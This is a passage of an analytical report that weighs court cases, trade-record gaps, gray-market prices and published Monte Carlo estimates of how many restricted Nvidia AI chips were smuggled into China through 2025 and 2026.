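Even if all 136,000 chips turned up in Malaysia and Indonesia, their sale might have broken the US rule on buyers with a Chinese headquarters or parent. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks through public records, found that Megaspeed has a web of beneficial owners who "may have ties" to the People's Republic of China. This doesn't necessarily contradict Nvidia's assurance that there are no Chinese shareholders, since a person in China can control a company through companies registered elsewhere. The finding is tentative, and it concerns Megaspeed's owners rather than the location of the chips.

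Megaspeed's contracts give it a plausible reason to buy on this scale. Some of the largest transactions were with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others*, which draws on documents reviewed by Reuters. These transactions include a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and an order worth $1.52 billion for 440 more. Both work out at about $3.4 million per system, which suggests that each system is a whole rack of chips rather than a single server. Both transactions amended an agreement to supply computing power from data centers abroad. The documents do not identify who would use that power or show any hardware going to China.

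On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Apex, Speedmatrix and four other companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or could become involved in diverting advanced chips (Eastland and Diaz, *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*). It can list a company on that ground without showing that the company has diverted anything. Alibaba responded that it had never diverted restricted chips.

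Suppliers now need a license to send the listed companies anything covered by US export controls, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, objects that the listing omits a footnote that usually extends such bans to goods made abroad with American technology, such as Nvidia's chips, which are mostly made in Taiwan. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, a BIS spokesperson rejected this reading and said that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now illegal, wherever it was made. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* largely agrees with BIS, because a separate rule already covers advanced chips worldwide.

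Either way, the listing affects future purchases and doesn't help anyone find the chips Megaspeed already had. Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, has meanwhile replaced Megaspeed with another cloud provider, Zenlayer, at its Malaysian computing hub, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital's data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). Nvidia's catalogue of 86,000 chips may therefore already be out of date.

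### A rack in Shanghai

Four days after the blacklisting, Bloomberg reported that a restricted Nvidia system was in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang, who Megaspeed says left the company in August 2025. The system was a GB300 NVL72, a Gigabyte-built rack with 72 Blackwell chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had earlier argued that such racks are too big and heavy to smuggle easily, according to *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China*.

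Newsbricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* (2026) reports that a local company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged the rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million), and that the Chinese filings listed serial numbers. On November 30, Gigabyte announced that it had matched these numbers to a shipment it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. It described the rack as a sample unit exported legally under a contract that prohibited resale, and said it did not know how the rack had reached Shanghai. It had since sent the same customer a few smaller shipments.

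Gigabyte did not name the customer but said it was not one of the seven companies on the new blacklist. Bloomberg did not establish that Megaspeed had diverted the rack, so there is not enough evidence to count these 72 chips as the first of the missing 50,000 to be found. They may have come through a separate buyer whom nobody had been watching.

The rack has the computing power of only about 170 H100e, but it is unusually good evidence because the same serial numbers appear in the manufacturer's shipping records and in a Chinese financial document. Bloomberg also reported that the rack had been installed in a data center, which most of the court cases do not establish for their chips.

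There may be more equipment at the same address. Reuters found Chinese central bank records showing that companies linked to Alice Huang had used up to $270 million of AI computing equipment to raise money. According to the records, much of it was at that data center. At Megaspeed's average import price, $270 million would buy about 8,000 chips. This is a rough upper limit, because the records cover AI equipment in general and restricted chips cost more in China.

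The loan records also show that Chinese owners can declare chips to a lender even when Washington cannot account for them. A company that wants to borrow against its chips has to document them, so Chinese authorities could use such filings to find unregistered capacity in their own territory if they chose to.

### Servers that China counted and Malaysia did not

The same kind of subtraction works with two countries' trade records. When a server goes from Malaysia to China, Malaysian customs should record an export and Chinese customs an import. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes a September 2026 analysis that compared the two sets of figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, leaving a gap of $3.2 billion.

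Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction. The shipper has a reason to hide the goods when they leave Malaysia, because the papers could expose a breach of US controls, while the importer in China, where resale is legal, has much less to hide. On October 15, 2026, Malaysian customs officers inspected a consignment in the free trade zone at the country's main airport and found 30 servers with advanced AI chips declared as "electric components", according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). If the consignment had left under that description, Malaysia's figures for server exports would not have included it.

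But two countries' records rarely match, even when nobody is smuggling.

Re-exports are the biggest problem here. Customs offices generally assign an import to the country where the goods were made and an export to the last known destination. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a trader in Singapore or Hong Kong who sells it on to China, China records an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia records an export to Singapore or Hong Kong. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn assembles server racks in Johor, Malaysia, and that Super Micro's new plant there can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. Many of these servers may contain no restricted chips.

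The place-of-origin rule can also hide smuggling. If a server made in Taiwan passes through Malaysia and the Chinese importer declares its true origin, the statistics count it as a Taiwanese product and it adds nothing to the gap.

Differences in **valuation** explain less of the gap. Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values don't, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's customs BoP gap is not a customs problem* describes this difference as small. Traders' margins could matter more. Epoch AI puts resale prices for smuggled hardware at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Even if every server doubled in price between the two customs offices and freight added 10 percent, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would become $1.3 billion, leaving $2.5 billion unexplained.

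Product codes are harder to assess. One customs office may class a shipment as servers while the other classes it as computer parts or processing units. The mismatch could come from a mistake, a difference in practice or a lie by the shipper, and the statistics look the same in each case.

For all goods together, such differences can largely cancel out. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' article, the cumulative gap between American and Chinese records for 2018 to 2024 was just 1.3 percent, although there were larger shifts within the period. Errors have much less chance to cancel in a single product traded between two countries, so a large gap in servers is weaker evidence than an equally large gap in total trade would be. Still, China's figure is more than six times Malaysia's. Epoch AI calls the data "consistent with" more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips, and the data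 support little more than that. Malaysia's exports of servers to Hong Kong and Singapore would be a useful check, because a matching surplus there would point to ordinary re-exports.

According to Taiwanese government data in TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors in the first four months of 2025 alone. The whole two-year gap is about half that amount, so a large outflow to China could have occurred while most of the imports stayed in Malaysian data centers.

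### The gap in H100-equivalents

In Epoch AI's list of cases, the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Super Micro case correspond to about 141,000 H100e, or roughly $17,700 per H100e. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap comes to about 180,000 H100e of computing power, though other reasonable prices give quite different results.

| Price used | Dollars per H100e | H100e in a $3.2 billion gap |
|---|---|---|
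| Super Micro case, about half B200s | 17,700 | 180,000 |
| Megaspeed's missing chips, mostly B200s | 15,300 | 209,000 |
| Cases involving only H100s | 25,000 | 128,000 |
| Super Micro price, doubled for resale | 35,500 | 90,000 |

The last row applies if importers declared the gray-market price they paid rather than the manufacturer's price. Every row assumes that the whole gap consists of servers with restricted chips. If half of the gap came from ordinary servers and bookkeeping differences, each result would fall by half.

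The 180,000 H100e in the trade gap cannot simply be added to the known cases, because many of the same servers may be counted in both. Several of the American prosecutions describe shipments through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, including the 27 servers that Greg Lui allegedly sent to Kuala Lumpur. If Megaspeed's missing chips, which Epoch AI values at about 111,000 H100e, went to China, they probably left from Malaysia or Indonesia. The trade gap and Megaspeed's missing chips together total between 180,000 H100e, if the gap includes all of those chips, and 291,000, if it includes none. Public data do not show which figure is closer.

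Adding the gap to Epoch AI's estimate of all smuggling, 660,000 H100e, would be a worse mistake. Epoch AI's model already scales up the known cases to allow for undetected shipments, so adding the gap would count undetected shipments through Malaysia twice. The trade data are more useful as a rough check. They suggest that a flow of the size Epoch AI assumes could have passed through the region's ports, and they leave out chips that reached China from Thailand, Vietnam or elsewhere.

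### Shipments that name the chip

C4ADS searched trade records that identify the sender, recipient and chip model of individual shipments. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is close to the price of one H100 server. At Epoch AI's Super Micro price, the total would be about 750 H100e.

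A similar search, AEOW/INPACT's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), found six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth a total of $642,060, for two Chinese companies. The investigators identified one of the companies, Suzhou Etron Technologies, by tracing a company in Vietnam called Etron. The six shipments may overlap with C4ADS's 50.

These records are far more specific than a trade gap because they concern particular chips rather than a difference between two totals, but they cover very little. The shipments C4ADS identified equal 0.4 percent of the gap between Malaysia and China, even though they span three transit countries and a longer period. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly, and believes its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume.

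A search by name will miss an H100 server that a smuggler describes as electric components. The 30 servers that Malaysian customs seized in October 2026 were worth about $12.2 million. In June, customs had stopped another 72 servers declared as computer parts, which The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) values at about $13 million. Each consignment was worth nearly as much as all the shipments C4ADS found by name over three years.

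## The resale market inside China

Once a server has reached China, reselling it there is legal as long as the seller pays the taxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. Dealers can therefore sell openly, and reporters can count them, ask their prices and sometimes read their contracts.

The trade used to be more discreet. Reuters' *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips* describes a June 2023 visit to Huaqiangbei, the electronics district of Shenzhen. Shops there did not display A100s, but two vendors offered small numbers to anyone who asked quietly, at $20,000 each, double the usual price. By July 2025, sellers were advertising complete B200 servers on the social media apps Douyin and Xiaohongshu. Some were promising B300s, which were not yet on the market.

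### Counting sellers and their stock

The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising banned AI chips online in July 2024 and contacted 25 of them. Buyers could usually get chips within weeks, and some sellers offered servers with eight high-end chips for around $300,000, according to Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market*. A month later, The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11 of them. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Another showed evidence of a single shipment of more than 2,000 chips, worth $103 million, from Hong Kong to the mainland, according to The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China*.

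The number of sellers is a poor guide to how many chips are sold. If 70 distributors each sold two dozen chips a month, they would sell about 20,000 a year. If 100 stores each filled one order of 250 chips a month, they would sell 300,000 a year. Both assumptions fit what some vendors told reporters, so models that start from the number of vendors can give very different totals.

CNAS researchers tried to count the stock by searching three Chinese online marketplaces, where they found 132 listings from sellers in China. Listings that gave a quantity averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for single cards. The researchers put the implied total at around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but called the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

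The listings may well overstate the stock. The total works out at about 760 chips per listing, so it appears to apply the averages to sellers who gave no quantity. It would also count the same lot more than once if several brokers offered it. In September 2024, a Chinese startup founder estimated that there were more than 100,000 H100s in the whole country. Unless the true number was several times that, the total would mean that a large part of China's H100s were for sale at once.

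In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had been sold in China in the three months after Washington restricted the H20. The report drew on sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. The B200 was the most sought-after model. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e, assuming 55 percent were B200s.

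One company, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million of those sales. At the quoted price of 3 to 3.5 million yuan for a server with eight B200s, that would be between 800 and 950 servers. One seller this large matters more to the total than dozens of small shops, so a reporter could visit nearly every store in Shenzhen and still miss much of the market.

The contracts are better evidence than advertisements, but they may cover chips that also appear in the court cases. Super Micro's servers were prominent in the Financial Times' findings, which cover the weeks when the company's former executives allegedly helped divert $510 million worth of them. Super Micro and Asus, whose logos appeared on boxes in the sellers' photographs, denied knowing how their products reached the sellers. Nvidia told the newspaper that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

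### What a markup measures

Resale prices vary more between deals than Epoch AI's range of 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price suggests. In its list of cases, a trader named Leslie Zhou handled about $50 million worth of chips that sold for $103 million, roughly twice as much. A broker called Mike handled $180 million worth that sold for $230 million, or 1.3 times as much.

Part of the markup pays for **risk**. Suppose a smuggler buys a server for a price C, sells it for m times that price, and loses a share p of the servers on the way. He breaks even when (1 − p) × m × C = C, which gives:

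p = 1 − 1/m

A smuggler who sells servers for 1.5 times what he paid can lose one in three and still break even. If he sells them for twice what he paid, he can lose half. He also has to pay for freight and middlemen, and wants some reward for risking prison, so over time his losses should be smaller than these break-even rates.

The rest of the markup reflects scarcity. When few servers arrive, the buyers who need them most outbid the others, and the price can rise far above what the risk alone would require. A rising markup shows that supply has fallen behind demand, but not whether supply shrank or demand grew. Prices can rise even as the number of smuggled chips grows, if demand grows faster.

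A falling markup could likewise mean either that more smuggled chips are arriving or that buyers have found a legal alternative. The market quieted in July 2025 after Nvidia announced that the US government would soon license the H20 again, though there was no sign that smugglers had brought in more B200s.

Rents are a useful check because a customer who rents a chip needs one that works. In September 2024, the Financial Times found that renting top Nvidia chips cost about $6 an hour in China and $10 in the United States, according to Euro2day's *Φθηνότερα νοικιάζονται τα τσιπ της Nvidia στην Κίνα από τις ΗΠΑ!*. That discount would be hard to explain if chips were scarce. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports that by mid-2026, Chinese rents matched or exceeded American ones.

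### Prices in 2026

Most of the published quotes from 2026 are for a server with eight B300s. Reuters spoke to four industry sources for its April figure, and their account appears in The Standard's *Prices of Nvidias B300 server at US1 million in China*. The Financial Times asked chip traders in mid-2026, and *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) relays the newspaper's November figure. The October quote in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* comes from one person and covers Blackwell servers in general, which would include the B200.

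Washington Post reporters visited Huaqiangbei in November, according to Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026). The Insider's *WP*, a Russian summary of the same article, adds that one trader had to phone suppliers for a quote. The December figure comes from three resellers who spoke to the South China Morning Post, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026).

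| Date | Price in China | US price used for comparison | Approximate markup | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan | $500,000 | 1.1 | The Standard |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $550,000 | 1.8 | The Standard |
| Mid-2026 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | Nearly $400,000 | 2.8 | Tom's Hardware |
| September 2026 | $2 million | $500,000–600,000 | 3.3–4 | The Insider |
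| End of October 2026 | Over 20 million yuan | Not given | – | CNA |
| Early November 2026 | $2.8 million | $600,000 | 4.7 | Downing |
| Late November 2026 | $3–3.4 million | $500,000–600,000 | 5–7 | Ferreira |
| Early December 2026 | 22 million yuan ($3 million) | $770,000–1.2 million | 2.5–4 | Freedom Bunker |

The server's price in yuan rose more than fivefold in about a year. That price is a better guide than the markup because reports disagree widely about what the server costs in the United States. The markup appears to fall between November and December only because the U.S. price figure is higher.

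The markup of 1.1 in the first row is surprisingly low, since a smuggler could then afford to lose only about one server in eleven. The Keelung case offers a rough check on the quoted prices. The defendants allegedly made about $287,000 per server in January 2026. Added to a purchase price of $500,000, that suggests a sale price of about 5.5 million yuan, which is between the quotes for late 2025 and April.

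Reuters' sources attributed the rise to the crackdown on smuggling, especially the Super Micro charges in March 2026, and to strong demand from Chinese technology companies. Prices for older chips rose too. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan, about three times as much as a year earlier. The price of a server built around the A100, a chip from 2020, rose from about 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000 in roughly half a year.

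A worldwide shortage can't explain Chinese resale prices in late 2026. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that after the new US rule on remote access took effect in November, sellers outside China offered thousands of B300s, many of them meant for data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. American rents for the B300 fell by about 7 percent from their October level. But a reseller in Shenzhen told the South China Morning Post that B300 servers had "long been out of stock" there. Moving chips into China had probably become harder, though the rule also gave companies that could no longer rent abroad a new reason to buy at home.

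The reward for smuggling a server into China has also grown. In mid-2025, a seller could make more than $100,000 on a B200 server. In late 2026, a B300 server cost around $2.4 million more in China than in the United States, and everyone along the smuggling route shared that difference. Yet a Shenzhen trader named Wu told The Washington Post that high prices were bad for business because hardly anyone buys beyond a certain point.

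All of these are asking prices, and some of the advertised servers may not exist. The Washington Post's reporters could not verify that any B300 servers were available, according to Dir.bg's *Американските санкции не спират търговията с чипове на Nvidia в Китай*. Traders keep their stock in warehouses and show it only after a buyer pays in advance. People in the trade warned that many sellers on Douyin could be middlemen or scammers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*.

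The 96-million-yuan loan secured on the rack in Shanghai is firmer evidence, because a lender risked money on it. The loan works out to about 10.7 million yuan per eight chips, and lenders usually advance less than the collateral is worth.

### Who buys

In 2023, vendors told Reuters that their customers were mostly app developers, startups, researchers and gamers. Orders grew quickly after that. In one case listed by Epoch AI, a broker who calls himself William arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was so large that it triggered an on-site inspection by Nvidia.

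Reuters' sources said in April 2026 that many large technology companies avoid keeping Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of US sanctions. They can instead rent it from data center operators who buy on the gray market. A one-year lease on a B300 server cost as much as 190,000 yuan a month at the time. At that rate, an owner who paid 7 million yuan for the server would need about three years of rent to recover the price.

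Some of these companies also have a legal supply. Several major internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the months before November 2026, one person told Reuters, while about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. That stockpile is nearly as large as Epoch AI's central estimate of all chips smuggled through 2025. If Beijing released it, gray-market prices would probably fall even with smuggling at the same rate.

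Some chips on the market leave China. One Shenzhen vendor told The Washington Post that Russians and Iranians had been buying Nvidia chips from him for four or five years.

Universities and research institutes buy much less, but they leave better records because they publish tenders. TechCentral's *China acquires Nvidia chips despite US ban* (2024) reported that military bodies, state-run AI institutes and universities had bought small batches of banned chips over the previous year, mostly from little-known suppliers. According to investingLive, Reuters reviewed hundreds of tender documents in April 2024 and found ten Chinese entities that had acquired restricted chips inside servers made by Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte.

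C4ADS found that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, in a later period, July 2025 to January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defense industry. The 56 chips would fill only seven servers, but they appeared in contracts worth millions of dollars that also covered other goods, and the count includes only chips named in the documents. At about $30,000 each, the chips were probably not B200s or B300s, which cost at least $50,000 each on the gray market at the time.

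### Claims about named companies

Few reports connect smuggled chips to a particular AI developer. In December 2025, The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had built its new model with thousands of chips that had been dismantled abroad and smuggled into China. No court has examined the claim. Nvidia called it "far-fetched" and said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, while DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*.

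Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said in the summer of 2026 that Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, had accessed high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026). This accusation is easily confused with the previous one, but even if it is true, it concerns chips used abroad and does not add to the number smuggled into China.

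The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026) cites an October 2026 report that tied 32 B300s to the operator China Telecom through an exposed monitoring tool. That many chips would fill only four servers. Unlike an advertisement, data from a monitoring tool could show that chips are running, but the link to China Telecom rests on a single report.

### Gaming and workstation cards

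The shortage has also created demand for cards that Nvidia designed for video games and workstations. The Financial Times reported in mid-2026 that Chinese companies had been modifying gaming cards to run AI models. The price of the RTX 6000 Pro, a restricted workstation card, rose from about 50,000 yuan at the start of the year to as much as 130,000. Startups want it for its memory, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. These cards are easier to find than servers, and Washington Post reporters saw both the RTX 6000 Pro and the RTX 5090, a gaming card, in Huaqiangbei.

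Chinese buyers acquired more than a million gaming and workstation cards in 2026, according to Financial Times figures that Downing cites. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered over 3 million of another workstation card, the RTX Pro 5500, which complies with US export rules. Many of these cards are therefore neither smuggled nor gray-market, and the total acquired in 2026 does not show how many will run AI models.

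The chips identified in Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases are all data center chips, such as the A100, H100 and B200. A register limited to such chips would also omit smaller gaming cards. If a million of these cards each did a tenth of an H100's work, they would add 100,000 H100e. They would be less useful for the largest models, because each card has much less memory than an H100 and a large model would have to be split across more cards. This matters less for smaller open-weight models, so an inference cap that ignored gaming cards would leave a legal way around it.

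## Estimates of the total number smuggled

Court cases, missing inventory and dealers' offers each show only part of the trade. Three groups of researchers have tried to estimate the total from such evidence, and Epoch AI's April 2026 study is the most detailed. Its central estimate is that 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

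All three groups used Monte Carlo simulation. The researcher assigns a range to each uncertain quantity, such as the number of dealers. A computer then draws a random value from each range, calculates the total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The spread of the totals is the estimate. The method shows how uncertainties combine, but it cannot correct a badly guessed range.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. An estimate based on chips diverted from legal supply chains gives about 530,000 H100e, and one based on chips resold inside China gives about 700,000. Epoch AI assumes every smuggled chip is both diverted and resold, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

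### From allegations to arrivals

The diversion calculation begins with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which adds up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Super Micro accounts for 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed for 111,000, together about nine-tenths of the total. The remaining cases, which range from a student's six A100s to 10,000 H100s allegedly diverted by a company called Aperia, add up to about 30,000 H100e. The list leaves out attempts known to have failed. For Hao Global, it includes only the 1,776 H100s believed, based on the plea deal, to have reached China.

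Some of the other chips may never have arrived, and some of the allegations may be false or exaggerated. Epoch AI therefore discounts the list twice. It first gives each case its own range, such as half to all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Super Micro case, and none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It then counts only about 80 percent of the remainder (90 percent interval 61 to 94 percent) to allow for inaccurate reporting.

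Using the middle of each range, Super Micro contributes about 106,000 H100e, Megaspeed 55,000 and the other cases 30,000. After the general discount, about 153,000 H100e remain. The published result implies a somewhat lower figure. A median total of 530,000 and a detection rate of about 25 percent mean that roughly 130,000 H100e count as both detected and delivered, or 47 percent of the amount alleged. The whole calculation then comes down to

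T = A × r / d

where A is the alleged amount, r the share of it that counts as having arrived, and d the detection rate:

282,000 × 0.47 / 0.25 ≈ 530,000

### The detection rate

The detection rate is the share of smuggled computing power that prosecutions or reporting have revealed. Nobody can measure it directly, because that would require knowing the total. It also affects the estimate more than any other factor on the diversion side.

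| Detection rate | Total smuggled through 2025 (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 530,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 |
| 80% | 165,000 |

These are point calculations that hold the delivered amount fixed, whereas the simulation varies all the inputs at once.

The main text of Epoch AI's study gives the rate a median of 25 percent and a 90 percent interval of 10 to 80 percent, but a footnote gives a median of 24.5 percent and an interval of 10 to 60 percent. The footnote probably describes what the simulation used. Ranges like these are often lognormal, in which case the median is the square root of the product of the interval's two ends. That would be 24.5 percent for an interval of 10 to 60 percent, which matches the footnote, and about 28 percent for 10 to 80 percent. The discrepancy mainly affects the lowest plausible totals, since an 80 percent rate implies a total about a quarter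 smaller than a 60 percent rate does.

Epoch AI based its median partly on estimates that authorities detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because the chip schemes involve financial fraud. Investigators who catch a repeat offender can also use invoices and bank transfers to trace earlier shipments they were too late to stop.

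The rate for chips is only an analogy with tax. A tax authority can audit a random sample of returns to learn how much evasion its ordinary checks miss, but nobody has inspected a random sample of Chinese data centers or Southeast Asian server exports.

The estimate also changes suddenly when a large scheme comes to light. Before Megaspeed's missing chips and the Super Micro charges became public, the other cases on the list would have added up to about 30,000 H100e. With the same 80 percent discount and 25 percent detection rate, the total would have been about 96,000, less than a fifth of the current estimate. If the current estimate of 530,000 is right, the detection rate at that time was below 5 percent. If investigators have now found the largest schemes, 25 percent could be too low, but they may also have missed another scheme of the same size.

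The estimate could be too high or too low. Large orders attract inspections and leave long paper trails, so the share of smuggled computing power that is detected should be higher than the share of schemes. But cases take time to become public. Epoch AI points out that BIS put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment became public, and other investigations into sales from 2025 may still be secret. Dividing a total in H100e by a detection rate also assumes that undetected smugglers handle the same mix of chips as detected ones. The two largest known cases involve many B200s, so the result will be too high if small traders mostly sell older chips.

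### From sellers to a total

The resale calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI adopted ranges from CNAS: 38 to 150 sellers, and 204 to 12,000 chips a year per seller. The second range runs from 17 chips a month to 1,000. Both are lognormal, so their midpoints are about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips:

75.5 × 1,565 ≈ 118,000 chips

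Some end users arrange their own imports and never deal with a seller whom a journalist could find. Dividing by Epoch AI's 82 percent for the visible market (90 percent interval 57 to 96 percent) allows for them and gives

118,000 / 0.82 ≈ 144,000 chips

The midpoints understate likely sales because a few very large sellers raise the average. With a range of 204 to 12,000, the average seller moves about 2,700 chips a year, far more than the midpoint of 1,565. If each seller's volume varied independently, 75 sellers would together sell around 200,000 chips rather than 118,000. But a supply shortage or a crackdown affects all sellers, so Epoch AI gave each simulated year a market-wide factor that they share and added individual differences on top. The interval would have been unrealistically wide with one average volume for the whole market, and unrealistically narrow with fully independent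 sellers.

Outside evidence suggests that sellers of this size exist. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen said that journalists at The Information interviewed participants in eight H100 smuggling networks in mid-2024. Each network provided evidence of transactions worth more than $100 million. At about $50,000 per chip, the price in one of the large orders reported that year, this would be more than 2,000 H100s per network. The assumed range implies that about 30 of the 75 sellers moved more than 2,000 chips in a year, so finding eight such networks is unsurprising. This evidence does not show how many smaller sellers there were.

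Fewer reporters counted sellers for 2025, so Epoch AI widened its range to between 20 and 200 sellers. It also divided the year into the months before, during and after the US restriction on the H20. For the middle period, April to July, it assumed that a single seller could have sold chips at a rate of up to 40,000 a year. This is plausible given the sales of Gate of the Era, the dealer that sold almost $400 million worth. At the prices quoted then, it would have sold between 6,400 and 7,600 B200s in three months, or 26,000 to 30,000 a year. Epoch AI again linked the three periods with a shared factor, because otherwise high and low draws would cancel out and make the 2025 estimate look more certain than it is.

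The resale calculation doesn't require a detection rate, but it can count some chips more than once. A chip that passes from an importer to a wholesaler to a broker can appear in the sales of all three, so multiplying the volume per seller by the number of sellers overcounts if the volumes that sellers described to reporters include trade among themselves. Both factors are also very uncertain, and high draws for the two often coincide, so the resale interval extends to 2.3 million H100e, compared with 1.6 million for the diversion estimate.

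### What averaging does to the estimate

Epoch AI combined the two results by averaging their simulated totals, with more weight on diversion because it draws on specific quantities in indictments. The combined median was 660,000, above the 615,000 midpoint between the two results (530,000 and 700,000), even though the diversion estimate was the lower one.

For example, suppose that each side has three equally likely results: 200,000, 500,000 and 1,250,000. The median on each side is 500,000. Averaging one result from each side gives nine equally likely combinations, with a median of 725,000, because a result of 1,250,000 on either side pulls the average above 500,000 whatever the other result is. The chance of getting the highest value falls from one in three to one in nine, since both sides must reach it. Averaging therefore raises the median and narrows the spread without adding any evidence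 about smuggling.

The higher median of 660,000 is partly a result of the method. Treating the two sides as separate measurements and combining them by ratio, which is natural for lognormal ranges, lowers the median to about 600,000. The difference is small compared with the interval, but 660,000 is still less precise than it looks.

The interval should narrow more if the errors on the two sides are independent. For example, if both are lognormal and diversion gets 60 percent of the weight, the average with independent errors has a median of about 660,000 and an interval of roughly 290,000 to 1.5 million, almost the published result. If the errors always moved together, the same weights would give a median of about 600,000 and an interval of 200,000 to 1.9 million.

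The largest uncertainty in the diversion estimate is the detection rate, and the largest in the resale estimate is the number of sellers, so an error in one doesn't affect the other. But the two estimates share some evidence. Five cases appear in both lists, although they total only about 9,000 H100e. The $1 billion in sales reported by the Financial Times also overlaps with the Super Micro case, but Epoch AI says it can't determine by how much.

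Both sides also depend on the assumption that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s. If the true share was much lower, both results are too high. The same researchers chose the ranges for both sides, knowing what CNAS had found. The errors are therefore partly correlated, and the published 90 percent interval should probably be somewhat wider at both ends.

### CNAS and ChinaTalk

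In June 2025, CNAS published a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its researchers simulated two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and export them to China. In the second, smugglers set up a working cloud company as a front, buy large volumes directly from chip makers or server builders, and send only some of the chips on to China. The researchers drew on reports from six news outlets but had to guess at much else, including the number of such fronts.

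CNAS also argued that Chinese developers had strong reasons to want these chips. Of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025 with known training hardware, only two had been trained on Chinese chips. That helps explain the demand but is weak evidence of how many chips were smuggled, since Chinese companies could legally buy A800s and H800s until late 2023. The legal supply also explains why the estimates start in 2024. Allen found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, and his industry sources dated large H100 operations to early 2024.

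CNAS (2023) calculated that, in the best case for smugglers, about 4 percent of the world's AI chip output in 2025 could go to China illegally. Epoch AI's central estimate in 2026 is equal to about 3 percent of the world's accumulated AI computing power. The first percentage is based on a year's output of chips and the second on an accumulated stock of computing power, but the 2026 estimate is not far from what looked like an upper limit in 2023.

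*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, estimates a cumulative total of 452,000 H100e, with a range of 193,500 to 1,345,000. Epoch AI dates the article to April 2025, but this must be an error for April 2026, because the article covers all of 2025 and discusses the Super Micro charges, which prosecutors brought in March 2026. ChinaTalk therefore had much the same evidence about 2025 as Epoch AI.

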